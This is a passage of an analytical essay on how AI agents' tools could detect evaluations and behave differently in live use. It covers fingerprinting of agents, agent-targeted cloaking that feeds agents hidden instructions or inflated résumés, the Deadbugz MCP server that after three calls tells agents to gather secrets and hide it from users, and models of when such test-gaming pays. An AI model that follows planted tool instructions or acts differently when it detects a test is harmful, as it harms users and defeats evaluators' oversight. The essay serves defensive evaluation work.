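Smalley (2026), in *European Commission: Meta likely broke the law by allowing scam ads*, reports a preliminary finding against Meta on 3 December. The finding concerns how Meta assessed and reduced the risk from scams, and does not depend on the library searches.

### A different model on the leaderboard

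LMArena ranks AI models by having people compare their answers head to head. In April 2025 Meta submitted a chat model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental", which briefly ranked second among the site's language models. Meta released a different model to the public as Llama-4 Maverick. According to Ferrara, LMArena acknowledged the discrepancy a few days later and said that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as LMArena expected. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and revised its rules to make evaluations fair and reproducible.

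Ferrara counts this as a defeat device because questions from LMArena went to the experimental model and everyone else's went to the released one. That stretches the term, since a defeat device is normally part of the product that customers get, and nobody could have found one by examining the released Maverick. It is also debatable whether Meta concealed the change. The tested model's name included the word "Experimental", though many people who saw the ranking would have thought the ranking applied to the model they could use.

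When customers receive the product itself, an evaluator can guard against substitution simply by getting a copy the way a customer would and testing that. This is much harder with an online service. A booking provider could run an honest server for evaluators and a dishonest one for everyone else, or a single server that switches between the two behaviors, and the two setups would look the same from outside. Ferrara's broader use of the term makes more sense for online services. The evaluator can't choose which server responds, so the only protection is to make requests that the provider can't distinguish from a customer's.

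### The cases compared

The table leaves out the smartphones, because D'Argenio and colleagues mention them only in passing.

| Case | Kind | Leak or test condition | Gain | How it came to light | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG refrigerators, Australia | Switching | Door shut for a sustained period | 738 kWh a year on the label; Choice measured 876 | Choice measured with the mode bypassed | From 2007 or later until the end of 2009 |
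| European cars, old cycle | Tuning | Fixed laboratory cycle | Gap of 4% in 2001, about 37% in 2016 | Researchers compared official and real fuel use | Until the change of cycle that began in 2017 |
| European cars, WLTP | Tuning | New laboratory cycle | Gap of 18% in 2021, 19% in 2023 | Meters in the cars | Continuing |
| Plug-in hybrids | Tuning | Assumed share of electric driving | 24 g/km officially, 145 on the road (2024) | Meters in the cars | Continuing |
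| Meta's Ad Library | Mainly tuning | Regulators' likely search terms | Japan did not require verification | Reuters obtained internal documents | From 2024; Reuters exposed it at the end of 2025 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | Substitution | Submission to LMArena | Second place, briefly | LMArena acknowledged that the released model differed | A few days |

In every row, the company could know or guess the test condition in advance, and the official test, run as usual, did not expose the problem. The evidence came instead from a second measurement, records of ordinary use, the released product or the company's own files. The list includes only uncovered cases, so it doesn't show how often such gaming happens or how long it usually lasts.

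How quickly a discrepancy is discovered seems to depend on how easily outsiders can see the product in normal use. The released Maverick was available for comparison, and the discrepancy came out within days. Choice needed a laboratory, but it could test the kind of refrigerator that shoppers were buying. The case of Meta's search service is the closest to that of an agent's tool, because regulators relied on a service that the company itself ran, and they learned what was happening behind it only through internal documents that were leaked or otherwise obtained.

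## How could an agent's tools recognise a test, and have any done so?

The provider of an agent's tool has more information than Meta, which could guess which words regulators would type into its Ad Library. Every request comes with details of who sent it, from where and with what software, and the provider can compare it with earlier requests from the same account. The amount of detail depends on the tool. An MCP server on the provider's machines receives tool calls, the client's name and a network address. A website can also run code in the agent's browser that records how the agent scrolls and types. A package installed on the company's own computer can examine that computer, much as malware does when it looks for an analyst's sandbox.

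### What reaches the tool

Each row of the table lists a kind of leak, why it tends to arise, and a check that an evaluator can make without the provider's help.

| What the tool receives | Why tests tend to differ | How an evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and account type | Providers issue separate test tokens, keys and card numbers | List every credential the harness sends, and mark any that a paying customer could not have |
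| Network origin and declared identity | Tests run from an office, a university or one data centre | Look up who owns the addresses on both sides, and compare the client names |
| Browser or client fingerprint | The test machine has its own screen, fonts, time zone and software versions | Send both kinds of session to a recording server and compare the logs |
| Data in the request | Testers invent travellers and reuse the same address or card | Mix test and live requests, and ask a colleague to sort them |
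| Mix of tasks | Testers favour hard or rare tasks, and repeat them | Compare how often each kind of task occurs in tests and in live logs |
| Timing and volume | A harness runs tasks in batches, often many at once | Compare the time of day, the gaps between calls and the calls per session |
| Account history | Testers open new accounts or reset them after each run | Compare each account's age and past orders with those of real customers |
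| Real consequences | The harness stops before payment, or cancels afterwards | Compare the share of sessions that end in a payment, a trip or a refund |

Researchers have closely measured the signals in the network, fingerprint and timing rows. The other rows are based mostly on how test environments work and how people tend to run tests.

An evaluator can find out what a provider receives by building a website that records its visitors and sending agents to it. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built nine such sites, most with some defence against bots, and recorded 1,383 visits by six AI agents, simpler bots and people. For each visit they logged the network address, the browser's properties and the first message of the encrypted connection. That message lists the encryption methods the visitor's software supports, and the contents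 and order of the list depend on the software. They could tell all six agents from people and from one another.

An evaluator needs to know whether the same agent looks different when it is being tested. The closest evidence concerns Browser Use, an agent that can run either on the user's own machine or in its developer's cloud. In Fayolle and colleagues' data, the local runs produced three patterns of first message and the cloud runs produced two, with none in common. The local runs came from one network and the cloud runs from 35. If a developer tested this agent on a laptop and then deployed it in the cloud, every website would have a very good way to tell testing from deployment before the page loaded.

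A website can respond to such a difference even when its operator doesn't intend to cheat, as happened in the same experiment. Cloudflare, whose services protect more than a fifth of websites, has a free feature for stopping bots. The feature let simple scrapers through even though they identified themselves as automated. Fayolle and colleagues concluded from the logs that it blocks only traffic from known data centres, and their scrapers were running from university addresses. A scraper that worked when tested at that university could therefore be blocked after being moved to a data centre.

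Browser details are easier to deal with. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven agents 1,000 times each through tasks that included booking a flight. The number of browser fingerprints that a local agent produced closely followed the number of machines it ran on, and three agents from different developers had identical fingerprints on the same Mac. Because the fingerprint mostly depends on the machine, an evaluator can largely prevent it from revealing a test by using the kind of machine that the live agent runs on.

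An agent's behaviour can identify it more reliably than its browser details. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which agent or person had produced each session. They scored it by F1, which combines how often its answers are right with how many cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. It scored 0.82 with browser details alone and 0.999 with typing, scrolling and mouse movements. The wording of a test can also change an agent's behaviour. In one task, the researchers told the agents to type with keystrokes and avoid pasting. Claude for Chrome, which otherwise fills a text field in a single step, was the only agent to switch. If an evaluator's prompt contained such an instruction and the prompt used in deployment did not, a website could detect the difference even with the same agent on the same machine.

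The harness also affects what websites record about an agent. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, put 14 AI models in the same harness and sent them to Wikipedia and Amazon. A classifier could often identify the model from its clicks, scrolls and timing. F1 was 96% for the most recognisable model and 45% for the least, while guessing would have given about 7%. But when the researchers switched to a second harness, a classifier trained on the first did little better than guessing. This suggests that the harness shapes the record about as strongly as the model does. A company that tests its agent in one harness and deploys it in another may be changing what every website records. Adding random pauses between actions does little to prevent identification, because the classifier recovered most of its accuracy after the researchers retrained it on sessions with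 pauses.

Their data collection also illustrates two of the less studied rows. Every model attempted the same 450 shopping tasks, taken from two public benchmarks, on the real Amazon site. This produced 6,300 sessions in which each request arrived 14 times, always from a browser with no history. Fresh browsers and repeated tasks are good experimental practice because they stop one run from affecting the next, but a shop that kept records could use them to pick out such sessions without studying timing.

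These accuracy figures probably overstate what a dishonest provider could do at first, because the researchers trained their classifiers on labelled sessions. A provider that has never knowingly seen a test has no such labels, so it has to notice that a session looks unfamiliar. Lugoloobi and colleagues simulated this by leaving one model out of the training data and measuring how well the classifier flagged it as unknown. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.6 for most models and 0.84 at best, but for one model it scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. If a company first tests with a test token and later runs the same harness under a live account, it has unintentionally given the provider labelled examples of that harness.

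Disguising the test can backfire. Some agents have a "stealth" mode that is supposed to make them look like ordinary visitors. Crawl4AI passed Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile in its normal mode but failed both in stealth mode. Fayolle and colleagues think this may be because the altered browser settings contradict one another. Stealth mode did get Crawl4AI past another Cloudflare check that had stopped it before. An evaluator only needs the agent to look the way it does in live use, not to look human, and the simplest way to achieve that is to run the live setup.

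### Signed identities

Websites have legitimate reasons to want agents to identify themselves. A site that receives too many requests usually blocks the network address they come from, which also shuts out anyone else who shares it. The user-agent string, a line in which a program names itself, is easy to fake. In October 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes standards for the internet, approved a working group to develop cryptographic proof of identity for bots. According to IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group's scope includes AI agents that act for users, but it designs its standards for sites that mainly serve people, so MCP servers are not the main target. The authentication standard was due for submission at the end of April 2026 but was still a draft in September.

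That draft is by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google. 

In Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the procedure has three steps:

1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key, and includes the web address and an expiry time, preferably no more than 24 hours away.
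3. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't prove who operates the agent or that the agent is harmless. Even so, a site can now limit one busy agent without blocking other agents, and an impostor can't use a well-behaved agent's name.

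The same signature also lets a site reliably identify a bot. Meunier and Major list "providing different content to bots" among the uses it supports, and a site only has to recognise the address to do this. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) gives the example of sites that don't want bots to read their prices. Nottingham's impression from anecdotes is that sites more often cut or alter information for bots they distrust than add any for bots they trust. Some people in the working group defend a site's right to choose what it shows each audience, while others worry that powerful sites could do so without anyone knowing.

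Whether signing an agent's requests reveals a test depends on the key. Meunier and Major advise operators who want to tell two of their agents apart to give them separate keys, published in separate places. This is sensible security practice, but if a company did it for its test agent and its live agent, every request would reveal whether it came from a test, as clearly as Duffel's test token does. If both agents use the same key, the signature doesn't distinguish them. If the live agent always signs its requests, leaving the test agent's requests unsigned also reveals the test.

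An outside auditor that signs with its own key reveals that it is an auditor. Signing with the company's key requires the company's cooperation, and the company may be reluctant to let anyone else act in its name. An unsigned visit avoids both problems, but the site may treat unsigned agents differently from the signed one that customers use. Nottingham points out that a bot that looks like an ordinary browser can probably still check what people receive. The auditor could compare that with what a signed agent receives. This would show whether the site treats bots and people differently, but not whether it treats auditors better.

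*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way around part of this conflict. A bot registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether the bot meets a policy. The bot can then prove to a website that the anchor has approved it without revealing which approved bot it is. The site can still limit each bot's requests, but it can't use the credential to recognise a particular bot or link separate visits. If an auditor and a company's live agent used the same anchor, the site couldn't tell them apart by their credentials.

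The proposal does not change the other layers, and Rescorla and Barnes note that a site may still identify bots by network address or fingerprint. A site that acted as its own anchor could also mark individual users by giving each a different key. The draft is early and has not yet had significant security analysis.

### Pages that only agents receive

A search of research preprints found no confirmed case of a tool that distinguished an AI evaluation from deployment. The search did not cover news reports or company disclosures, which may contain one. Outsiders would also have little to report about a well-made tool of this kind. The documented cases involve easier distinctions, either between agents and people or between a first inspection and later use.

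Websites have long used cloaking against search engines, and it also works on agents. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes an internal site built at the software company JFrog to demonstrate this. People who opened the site saw ordinary technical documentation. When the server identified an agent, it sent a page with instructions to authenticate using a secret key stored on the user's machine. The attack succeeded with all three models Zychlinski tried in the programming tool Cursor, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

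The experimenter owned the site, and Zychlinski doesn't report how many times each model visited, so the result shows that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how reliable it is. In the attack as Zychlinski describes it, the server sends the harmless page to people, to known security crawlers and to any visitor it can't identify. Like the car makers' software, it defaults to good behaviour in doubtful cases, so the attacker loses a few victims but avoids being caught.

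*OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes an even simpler trick, in which sites chose which page to serve based only on the user-agent string. SPLX, a company that sells AI security, built the sites. In one experiment, Atlas ranked five invented job candidates from their online résumés. The server sent AI visitors an inflated résumé for one of them, Natalie Carter, who came first with 88 points out of 100. When SPLX gave the model downloaded copies of the résumés shown to human visitors, Carter came last with 26.

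The two runs also differed in how the model got the files, but the other four candidates received exactly the same scores both times, so the inflated résumé probably caused the different result. The trick works only on agents that identify themselves in their user-agent string, and Wang and colleagues observe that many browsing agents send the same string as an ordinary browser. A site would need one of the other fingerprints to detect those agents.

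Both demonstrations used sites that researchers had built for the purpose. On the public web, Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth system leads suspected bots into AI-generated decoy pages to waste their time. Harmful cloaking seems harder to find. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) cites a developer who visited 300 sites with signed and unsigned identities. They found a handful of sites with alternative versions in Markdown, a plain text format that is easy for models to read, and one page with hidden text. The paper also cites earlier studies that found sites refusing AI visitors without declaring it in robots.txt, the file that lists a site's rules for bots.

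A site that separates agents from people doesn't necessarily separate a test agent from a live one. A careful test with the agent itself would reveal the different treatment, as it would for a booking site that charges agents more, but testing by hand or with an agent the site doesn't recognise could miss it. The same method could also separate tests from live use, because a server that can choose a page by user-agent string can choose one by test token or network address with equally little code.

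### Tools that changed after a while

The impostor package postmark-mcp, which began copying users' emails in version 1.0.16, is a weaker precedent than it seems. According to Snyk, a security company, version 1.0.0 appeared on 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.18 on 17 September. The 15 clean versions therefore lasted about two days at most, leaving little time to build the trust that Postmark described. Koi, the firm that discovered the theft, wrote that the package had become part of developers' daily work, which is hard to reconcile with those dates. Koi also offered a guess that 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth of them were in active use.

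How the attack worked is better established. The attacker added a single line of code that put a hidden recipient on outgoing emails. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also dates the change to version 1.0.16. By Koi's account, the line applied to every email, so the package did not distinguish test messages from real ones and would have leaked both.

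The Deadbugz campaign comes closer to a defeat device, because the same code behaves in two ways. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), written for Pillar Security, describes the campaign. On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account sent 23 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's software) within 74 minutes. Most would have connected the software to an MCP server called "productivity-suite", which offered one tool for formatting text and another for summarising it.

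The server counts the tool calls from each client and looks ordinary for the first three. After that, if the client requests the tool descriptions again, the server returns instructions for the agent to look for passwords, access keys and similar secrets, and to hide this from the user. Fogel confirmed the change by sending the server harmless text, and found the same logic in source code the account had published. No project had merged any of the pull requests when Pillar reviewed them, and Fogel reports no victims.

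Fogel calls the three-call delay a way to evade researchers, since a brief inspection would end before the instructions appeared. That is a reasonable reading of its effect, but its purpose is less certain, because a delay also gives users time to see the tools work before anything odd happens. Aonzo and colleagues use the older term "logic bomb" for code that behaves normally under inspection and activates only on a specific trigger. The term fits here whatever the tools' author intended.

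Under Ferrara's definition, the server contains a defeat device with respect to a short test, because the number of earlier calls is a property of the input, tends to be lower in a quick review than in live use, and triggers a change in behaviour that the server does not declare. The design resembles Fiat's timer and has the same one-sided error. The server behaves normally for anyone who makes only two calls, so it spares some live users, which matters little to the attacker, and a reviewer who stops there sees nothing wrong.

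A longer test would catch the same server, but the evaluator would have to make at least three calls from the same client and then request the tool descriptions again. A harness that reads the descriptions only when it connects would miss the change, however many calls it made. Fogel recommends that clients store a fingerprint of each tool's description when the user approves it, and ask for approval again if the description changes. This would catch Deadbugz when it changed its description, in a test or in live use. It would not catch a booking server that kept its description constant and changed only the price it charged.

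## How alike must test and live sessions be?

Suppose a provider's booking server gives everyone the same description but sometimes adds a hidden fee. For each request, the provider weighs what the fee would earn from a customer against what it would lose if the request came from an evaluator. No evaluator can match live use in every detail, so it matters how much difference the provider could profit from. A small difference can be more dangerous than a large one, depending on which sessions it appears in.

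### The provider's bet

The model below is original, uses only elementary probability, and has invented figures. Let $x$ stand for everything the tool receives in a session, such as the token, the network address and the traveller's details. The *test share* $q$ is the fraction of sessions reaching the tool that are tests. Misbehaving earns the provider $g$ in a live session and costs it $K$ in a test, where $K$ includes fines, lost customers and any other losses from failing.

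The provider can't observe directly whether a session is a test. It can, however, compare how common $x$ is in tests with how common it is in live use, which gives the *likelihood ratio*:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{test})}{P(x \mid \text{live})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that $x$ is equally common in both, and a ratio of 0 means that it never occurs in a test. Misbehaving pays on average when the expected gain from live sessions that look like $x$ exceeds the expected loss from tests that look like $x$:

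$$(1-q)\,P(x \mid \text{live})\,g \;>\; q\,P(x \mid \text{test})\,K$$

Rearranged, the provider misbehaves when

$$\Lambda(x) < \frac{(1-q)\,g}{q\,K}.$$

Tests don't have to be perfect copies of live sessions. Suppose that 1% of sessions are tests, and that failing one costs the provider €10,000, which is 1,000 times the €10 it earns from a single fee. The threshold is 0.99 / (0.01 × 1,000), or about 0.1, so the provider adds the fee only in sessions that are more than ten times as common in live use as in tests. If a certain network address were twice as common in live use, its ratio would be 0.5, and the provider would lose money by acting on that leak.

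If test and live sessions were identical, every ratio would be 1, and deterrence would need only

$$q \ge \frac{g}{g+K}.$$

With $K$ at 1,000 times $g$, this is about 0.1%. An evaluator with a 1% test share therefore runs ten times as many tests as it would need if tests were perfect copies of live sessions, so it can tolerate a tenfold difference. The table shows how quickly this margin disappears when the penalty is smaller.

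| Penalty divided by gain ($K/g$) | Test share needed if sessions are identical | How much rarer a feature can be in tests than in live use, at a 1% test share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | No margin: the provider misbehaves even if sessions are identical |
| 100 | 0.99% | Hardly at all |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | About 10 times |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | About 100 times |

The customer's identity is also part of $x$. If one company tests 1% of its own bookings and the provider's other customers never test, the provider can serve that company honestly and add fees for everyone else. The company's tests protect the others only if the provider can't tell which customer sent each request.

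### Why average likeness is not enough

A common way to compare two sets of sessions is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets that never overlap. It also determines how well anyone could tell the sets apart. If somebody shuffled equal numbers of test and live sessions together, the best possible detector would be right with probability

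$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{total variation distance}).$$

Now suppose that 5% of live sessions include a frequent-flyer number with past flights, which the evaluator's invented travellers never have, and that everything else matches. The distance is 0.05. The best detector calls a session live if it includes such a number and a test otherwise. It correctly labels every test but only 5% of live sessions, so it scores 52.5% overall, compared with 50% for guessing. An evaluator who trained a classifier and got that result would probably be pleased with the tests.

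But for those 5% of live sessions the likelihood ratio is exactly 0, which is below the threshold for any finite penalty. The provider can therefore add the fee to all of them, and no test will detect it. The other 95% have a ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and are well protected.

Volkswagen's one-sided detector exploited the same gap, since a trip that left every stored band could not be an official test. Contag and colleagues observe that regulators must rely on heavy fines because black-box tests almost never reveal such software. In this model, a heavy fine does not deter misconduct in sessions that tests never resemble, unless something other than a test can expose it.

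A leak with a larger distance can be harmless. If one version of the client program makes 60% of live requests and 40% of test requests, the distance is 0.2, four times as large as before, and the best detector is right 60% of the time. Yet the ratio is 0.67 when that version is present and 1.5 when it is absent, both far above 0.1. A provider that added fees whenever it saw that version would also add them in 40% of tests. An evaluator who ranked the two leaks by distance would fix the harmless one first.

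If the threshold $\tau$ is below 1, the share of live sessions in which misbehaving is worthwhile can't exceed the total variation distance divided by $1-\tau$. For a distance of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.1, that limit is about 5.6%. A small distance therefore means that few customers are exposed, but those customers may have no protection.

With a threshold of 0.1, tests need to include the frequent-flyer number only a tenth as often as live sessions do, or in 0.5% of tests. An evaluator who runs 10,000 tests a year would need about 50 with a genuine flight history. It is therefore worth listing the features that tests never contain and adding each to a few tests before working on features that are already roughly matched. The missing features are likely to be those that are expensive to include, such as a completed purchase, but this calculation suggests that an evaluator can afford to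 include them in a few tests.

### Linked sessions

Providers often see a series of sessions that they can link through an account, a card or a network address. Suppose that a live account makes 20 bookings, and that each has an independent 5% chance of including a frequent-flyer number with past flights. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

So the provider can identify 64% of live accounts within 20 bookings. It can then add fees to all later bookings from those accounts, whether or not they include the number. On average, this exposes 39% of a live account's 20 bookings to added fees, compared with 5% when the provider can't link bookings from the same account.

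The increase depends on how the feature is spread across accounts. If the same 5% of travellers give a number every time and the rest never do, only 5% of accounts can ever be recognised as live. An evaluator has to look at the histories of live accounts to know how it is spread, because separate sessions would look the same either way.

Leaks that are too weak to use in a single session can also add up. The likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply, so each request from the client version in the earlier example multiplies the account's ratio by 2/3, and each request from another version multiplies it by 3/2. Once an account has made six more requests with that version than with others, its ratio is 0.09, which is low enough to make misbehaving worthwhile. A live account whose user switches versions at random takes about 30 sessions on average to reach that point. *When Evaluation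 Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) similarly argues that weak or noisy cues may be enough, in the worst case, for an AI model to recognise its own tests if it can combine them over time.

Adding genuine flight histories to a few tests also works less well if the tool can link sessions from the same account. If the evaluator added them to a random 0.5% of tests, hardly any test account would use one twice. A live account that used one twice in 20 bookings would have a ratio of about 0.02, well below the threshold. The evaluator would do better to give a few test accounts a flight history and use it as often as a real traveller would. Opening a new account for every test breaks the links between tests, but it doesn't help if most live customers have old accounts.

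### A limit from information theory

The model so far needs a list of features and their frequencies. Santos-Grueiro instead derives a limit from one number, the *mutual information* $I$ between what arrives in a session and whether the session is a test. $I$ is the average amount by which seeing the session reduces uncertainty about whether it is a test. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If tests and live sessions are equally likely, $I$ is 0 when they are identical and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when every session can be identified as one or the other.

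Santos-Grueiro wrote the theorem for AI models under test, but it applies equally to a tool. Suppose that the tool's behaviour in a session causes a loss between 0 and $B$. The difference between its average loss in tests and in live use, called the behaviour gap here, satisfies

$$\text{gap} \le B\sqrt{2I}.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. A tool can respond to a test only through what it receives. Its behaviour therefore can't contain more information about whether this is a test than the session does.
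2. If the behaviour contains little information about that, its distribution must be similar in tests and in live use. Specifically, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most $\sqrt{2I}$.
3. The average of a quantity between 0 and $B$ can differ between two distributions by at most $B$ times their total variation distance.

In the frequent-flyer example, with tests and live sessions equally likely, $I$ is about 0.018 nats and the bound is about $0.19B$. The true maximum is $0.05B$, which a tool reaches by doing its worst in the 5% of live sessions with a frequent-flyer number and behaving perfectly in all others. The bound is almost four times the true maximum. It is closer for an account with 20 linked bookings, where the loss is for the account as a whole. There, $I$ is about 0.30 nats, the bound is $0.78B$ and the true maximum is $0.64B$. When $I$ is above 0.5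 nats, the bound exceeds $B$ and no longer rules anything out.

The bound is loose in the single-session case because it must hold for every possible leak that carries the same amount of information. A feature that appeared in 59.4% of live sessions and 40.6% of tests would also carry about 0.018 nats. A tool that misbehaved whenever it detected that feature would have a gap of almost $0.19B$, so a general formula based on $I$ could hardly be tighter.

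That tool would also fail 40.6% of its tests, and a provider facing the penalty in the example would never build it. The formula contains neither $q$ nor $K$, so it holds even for a provider that doesn't care about penalties, or for a tool that learned its behaviour without anyone intending it. But it gives the same figure for a leak that a penalty can neutralise and for one that no penalty can, so it is a poor guide to which leak an evaluator should close.

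The formula can also give a wrong result when applied to the actual mix of sessions. Santos-Grueiro states the theorem for any fixed mix, but the proof assumes that tests and live sessions are equally likely. Santos-Grueiro notes in the appendix that the constant changes when the mix is uneven. With a test share of 1%, $I$ in the example falls to about 0.0005 nats, because an observer who assumes that every session is live is already right 99% of the time. The formula then gives $0.032B$, which is less than the gap of $0.05B$ that a tool can produce. An evaluator can avoid the problem by calculating $I$ from equal numbers of test and live sessions, whatever the real test share is.

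The loss must also be defined the same way in both settings. Santos-Grueiro allows it to differ, but then the bound can fail completely. Suppose a tool always adds a fee, and the evaluator counts the fee as harmless in a sandbox, where no money moves, and as a loss of $B$ in live use. The gap is $B$ even if the sessions are identical and $I$ is 0. Counting the fee itself as a loss in both settings solves this. The paper also makes a smaller mistake in its appendix, where it derives a bound twice as large and drops the factor of 2 as a convention. This is harmless because the smaller bound is correct for losses between 0 and $B$.

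$I$ is hard to measure because a session can contain many details. Santos-Grueiro estimates how much a model knows about its situation by training a classifier on its internal activity, and warns that the information may be present even if the classifier fails to find it. The same is true of a classifier trained on an agent's requests. Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to retrain the model so that it stops representing the cues. An evaluator can't retrain somebody else's booking server, so they have to change what the server receives.

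### Ticket inspectors who stand out

The condition $q \ge g/(g+K)$ has a long history outside computing. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a branch of game theory that began with arms control in the 1960s. In an inspection game, the inspector has a limited number of checks and the other party has a reason to cheat, and the aim is to work out what each should do. The survey treats an inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data.

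*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) solves the simplest case, fare dodging. A passenger who buys a ticket pays the fare, while one who doesn't pays a fine if checked and nothing otherwise. The two choices cost the same on average when the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, that share is 5%. The provider's model gives the same answer, because compared with buying a ticket, a dodger gains €3 if not checked and loses €57 if checked, and 3/(3 + 57) is 5%.

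In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half of what the ticket inspectors cost, when in theory they should have covered the cost exactly. Avenhaus found that the inspectors checked passengers about as often as the formula required, and suggested that regular fare dodgers often recognised them before they could check anyone. The inspectors also paid too little attention to when and how often people travelled. Munich seems to have had roughly the right test share but the wrong likelihood ratios. Avenhaus considers this explanation likely but does not measure it. The case still shows how a formula that assumes checks are indistinguishable can fail when people can spot them coming.

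Game theorists usually let the inspector decide how often to inspect as the game goes on. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) explain in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* that the crime rate in the standard solution equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching someone. A heavier penalty lets inspectors inspect less but leaves the crime rate unchanged. In the provider's model, a heavier penalty does help, because the evaluator fixes the test share in advance. An evaluator who tests less whenever the tools look honest is playing the standard game and may lose that benefit.

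Ishikawa and Fontanari found that penalties can matter even in the standard game if the population is finite and people copy whoever is doing better. In their simulations, heavy and light penalties both suppressed crime better than moderate ones, but penalties stopped mattering when inspectors were extremely rare. Tool providers may not learn by copying one another, so these results are a weak guide to how they would respond. The value of fixing the test share in advance doesn't depend on these results.

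Game theorists call this commitment *inspector leadership*. Avenhaus shows that it can produce lawful behaviour even when inspections sometimes raise false alarms. Without it, that model has no stable outcome in which the inspected party always obeys the rules. An evaluator would lead by announcing what share of sessions are tests and sticking to that share, without revealing which sessions they are.

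A fixed budget of tests causes another problem. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods, facing someone who can count them. With one inspection left and $n$ periods to go, the inspector should use it in the current period with probability

$$\frac{1}{n+b},$$

where $b$ is the penalty divided by the reward for cheating. With 12 months left and a penalty of ten times the reward, that is 1/22, or about 4.5%, and the probability rises as the year goes on. If the inspector commits to this schedule, the other party obeys the rules as long as an inspection remains, and is free to cheat after the last one.

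A booking provider could count tests in the same way if it recognised them afterwards, for instance because the evaluator cancelled every ticket. If it also knew the evaluator's yearly budget, it would know when the last test was over. The evaluator can prevent this by deciding at random, separately for each session, whether to make it a test, so that the number of past tests doesn't help the provider predict whether the next session is one.

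### Tests that miss the misconduct

The provider's model assumes that misbehaving in a test always carries a penalty of $K$, but the evaluator may not notice the misbehavior. If the evaluator notices only one case in ten, the expected penalty falls from 1,000 times the gain to 100 times. At a 1% test share, this raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.99, which removes the tenfold margin.

Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, gives a more careful version of this condition. The setting is a network that pays independent operators to supply something like storage, wireless coverage or computing power. Honest operators sometimes fail an audit by accident, so what matters is how much *more* often a cheat fails. The penalty must be at least

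$$\frac{\text{gain from cheating}}{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{cheat}) - P(\text{fail} \mid \text{honest})}.$$

Suppose an audit catches a cheating operator 30% of the time and wrongly fails an honest one 5% of the time. To deter cheating, the penalty must then be at least 4 times the gain from cheating if the network audits every period, and 400 times if it audits 1% of periods at random. Qazi notes that this scaling holds only if operators don't know in advance when an audit is coming. If cheating doesn't raise the chance of failing an audit, no penalty for failing can deter it.

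How easily an evaluator can notice misconduct depends on what the tool does wrong. An evaluator can find a hidden fee by comparing the charge with the quote, but can't tell from the ticket whether the tool copied the passenger's passport number to another server. Qazi considers networks that sell AI computation the hardest to police, because a sample of a cheap substitute's output can be very hard to distinguish from genuine output.

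Misconduct can also be hard to distinguish from statistical noise. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a figure to an auditor over 12 rounds and overstates it by 5 percentage points. With a sample of 1,000 cases, the auditor allows about 3 points for sampling error and catches the overstatement at the first audit. When the company cuts the sample to 100 cases, the allowance grows to about 10 points and the overstatement passes. Burnat and Davidson prove that, within a certain range of overstatements, auditing every round would not help. Requiring at least 500 cases did help, though the same rule would penalise a company that really had fewer. An evaluator who finds one odd charge in 20 test bookings faces a similar difficulty, because fares can change between search and payment without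 any misconduct.

### Providers with little to lose

A higher penalty can make up for weak detection, but it also costs honest providers more, because their tools sometimes fail tests too. If an honest tool wrongly fails 5% of its tests, a 1% test share and a penalty of 1,000 times the gain $g$ cost its provider an average of half of $g$ per session. Qazi includes this cost as a limit on the design, because operators will leave a network whose payments don't cover it.

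For an anonymous provider, $K$ may be little more than the price of a new account. The impostor who published postmark-mcp had no honest business under that name to lose. If the penalty is only ten times the gain, even tests that perfectly copy live sessions would have to make up 9% of all sessions to deter cheating. If the penalty equals the gain, they would have to make up half. Qazi's model requires that starting again under a new identity cost at least as much as accepting the punishment, because otherwise the provider will start again. Deposits that the provider forfeits for cheating can raise that cost, but they also make it harder for honest newcomers to join.

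A company that can't impose a penalty can still use tests to find bad tools and stop using them. This works well against a provider that misbehaves at random or all the time, and the company doesn't need to know who or where the provider is. But a provider that isn't afraid of getting caught has no reason to be cautious, so some customers will pay the fee before a test uncovers the misbehavior.

### What the provider knows

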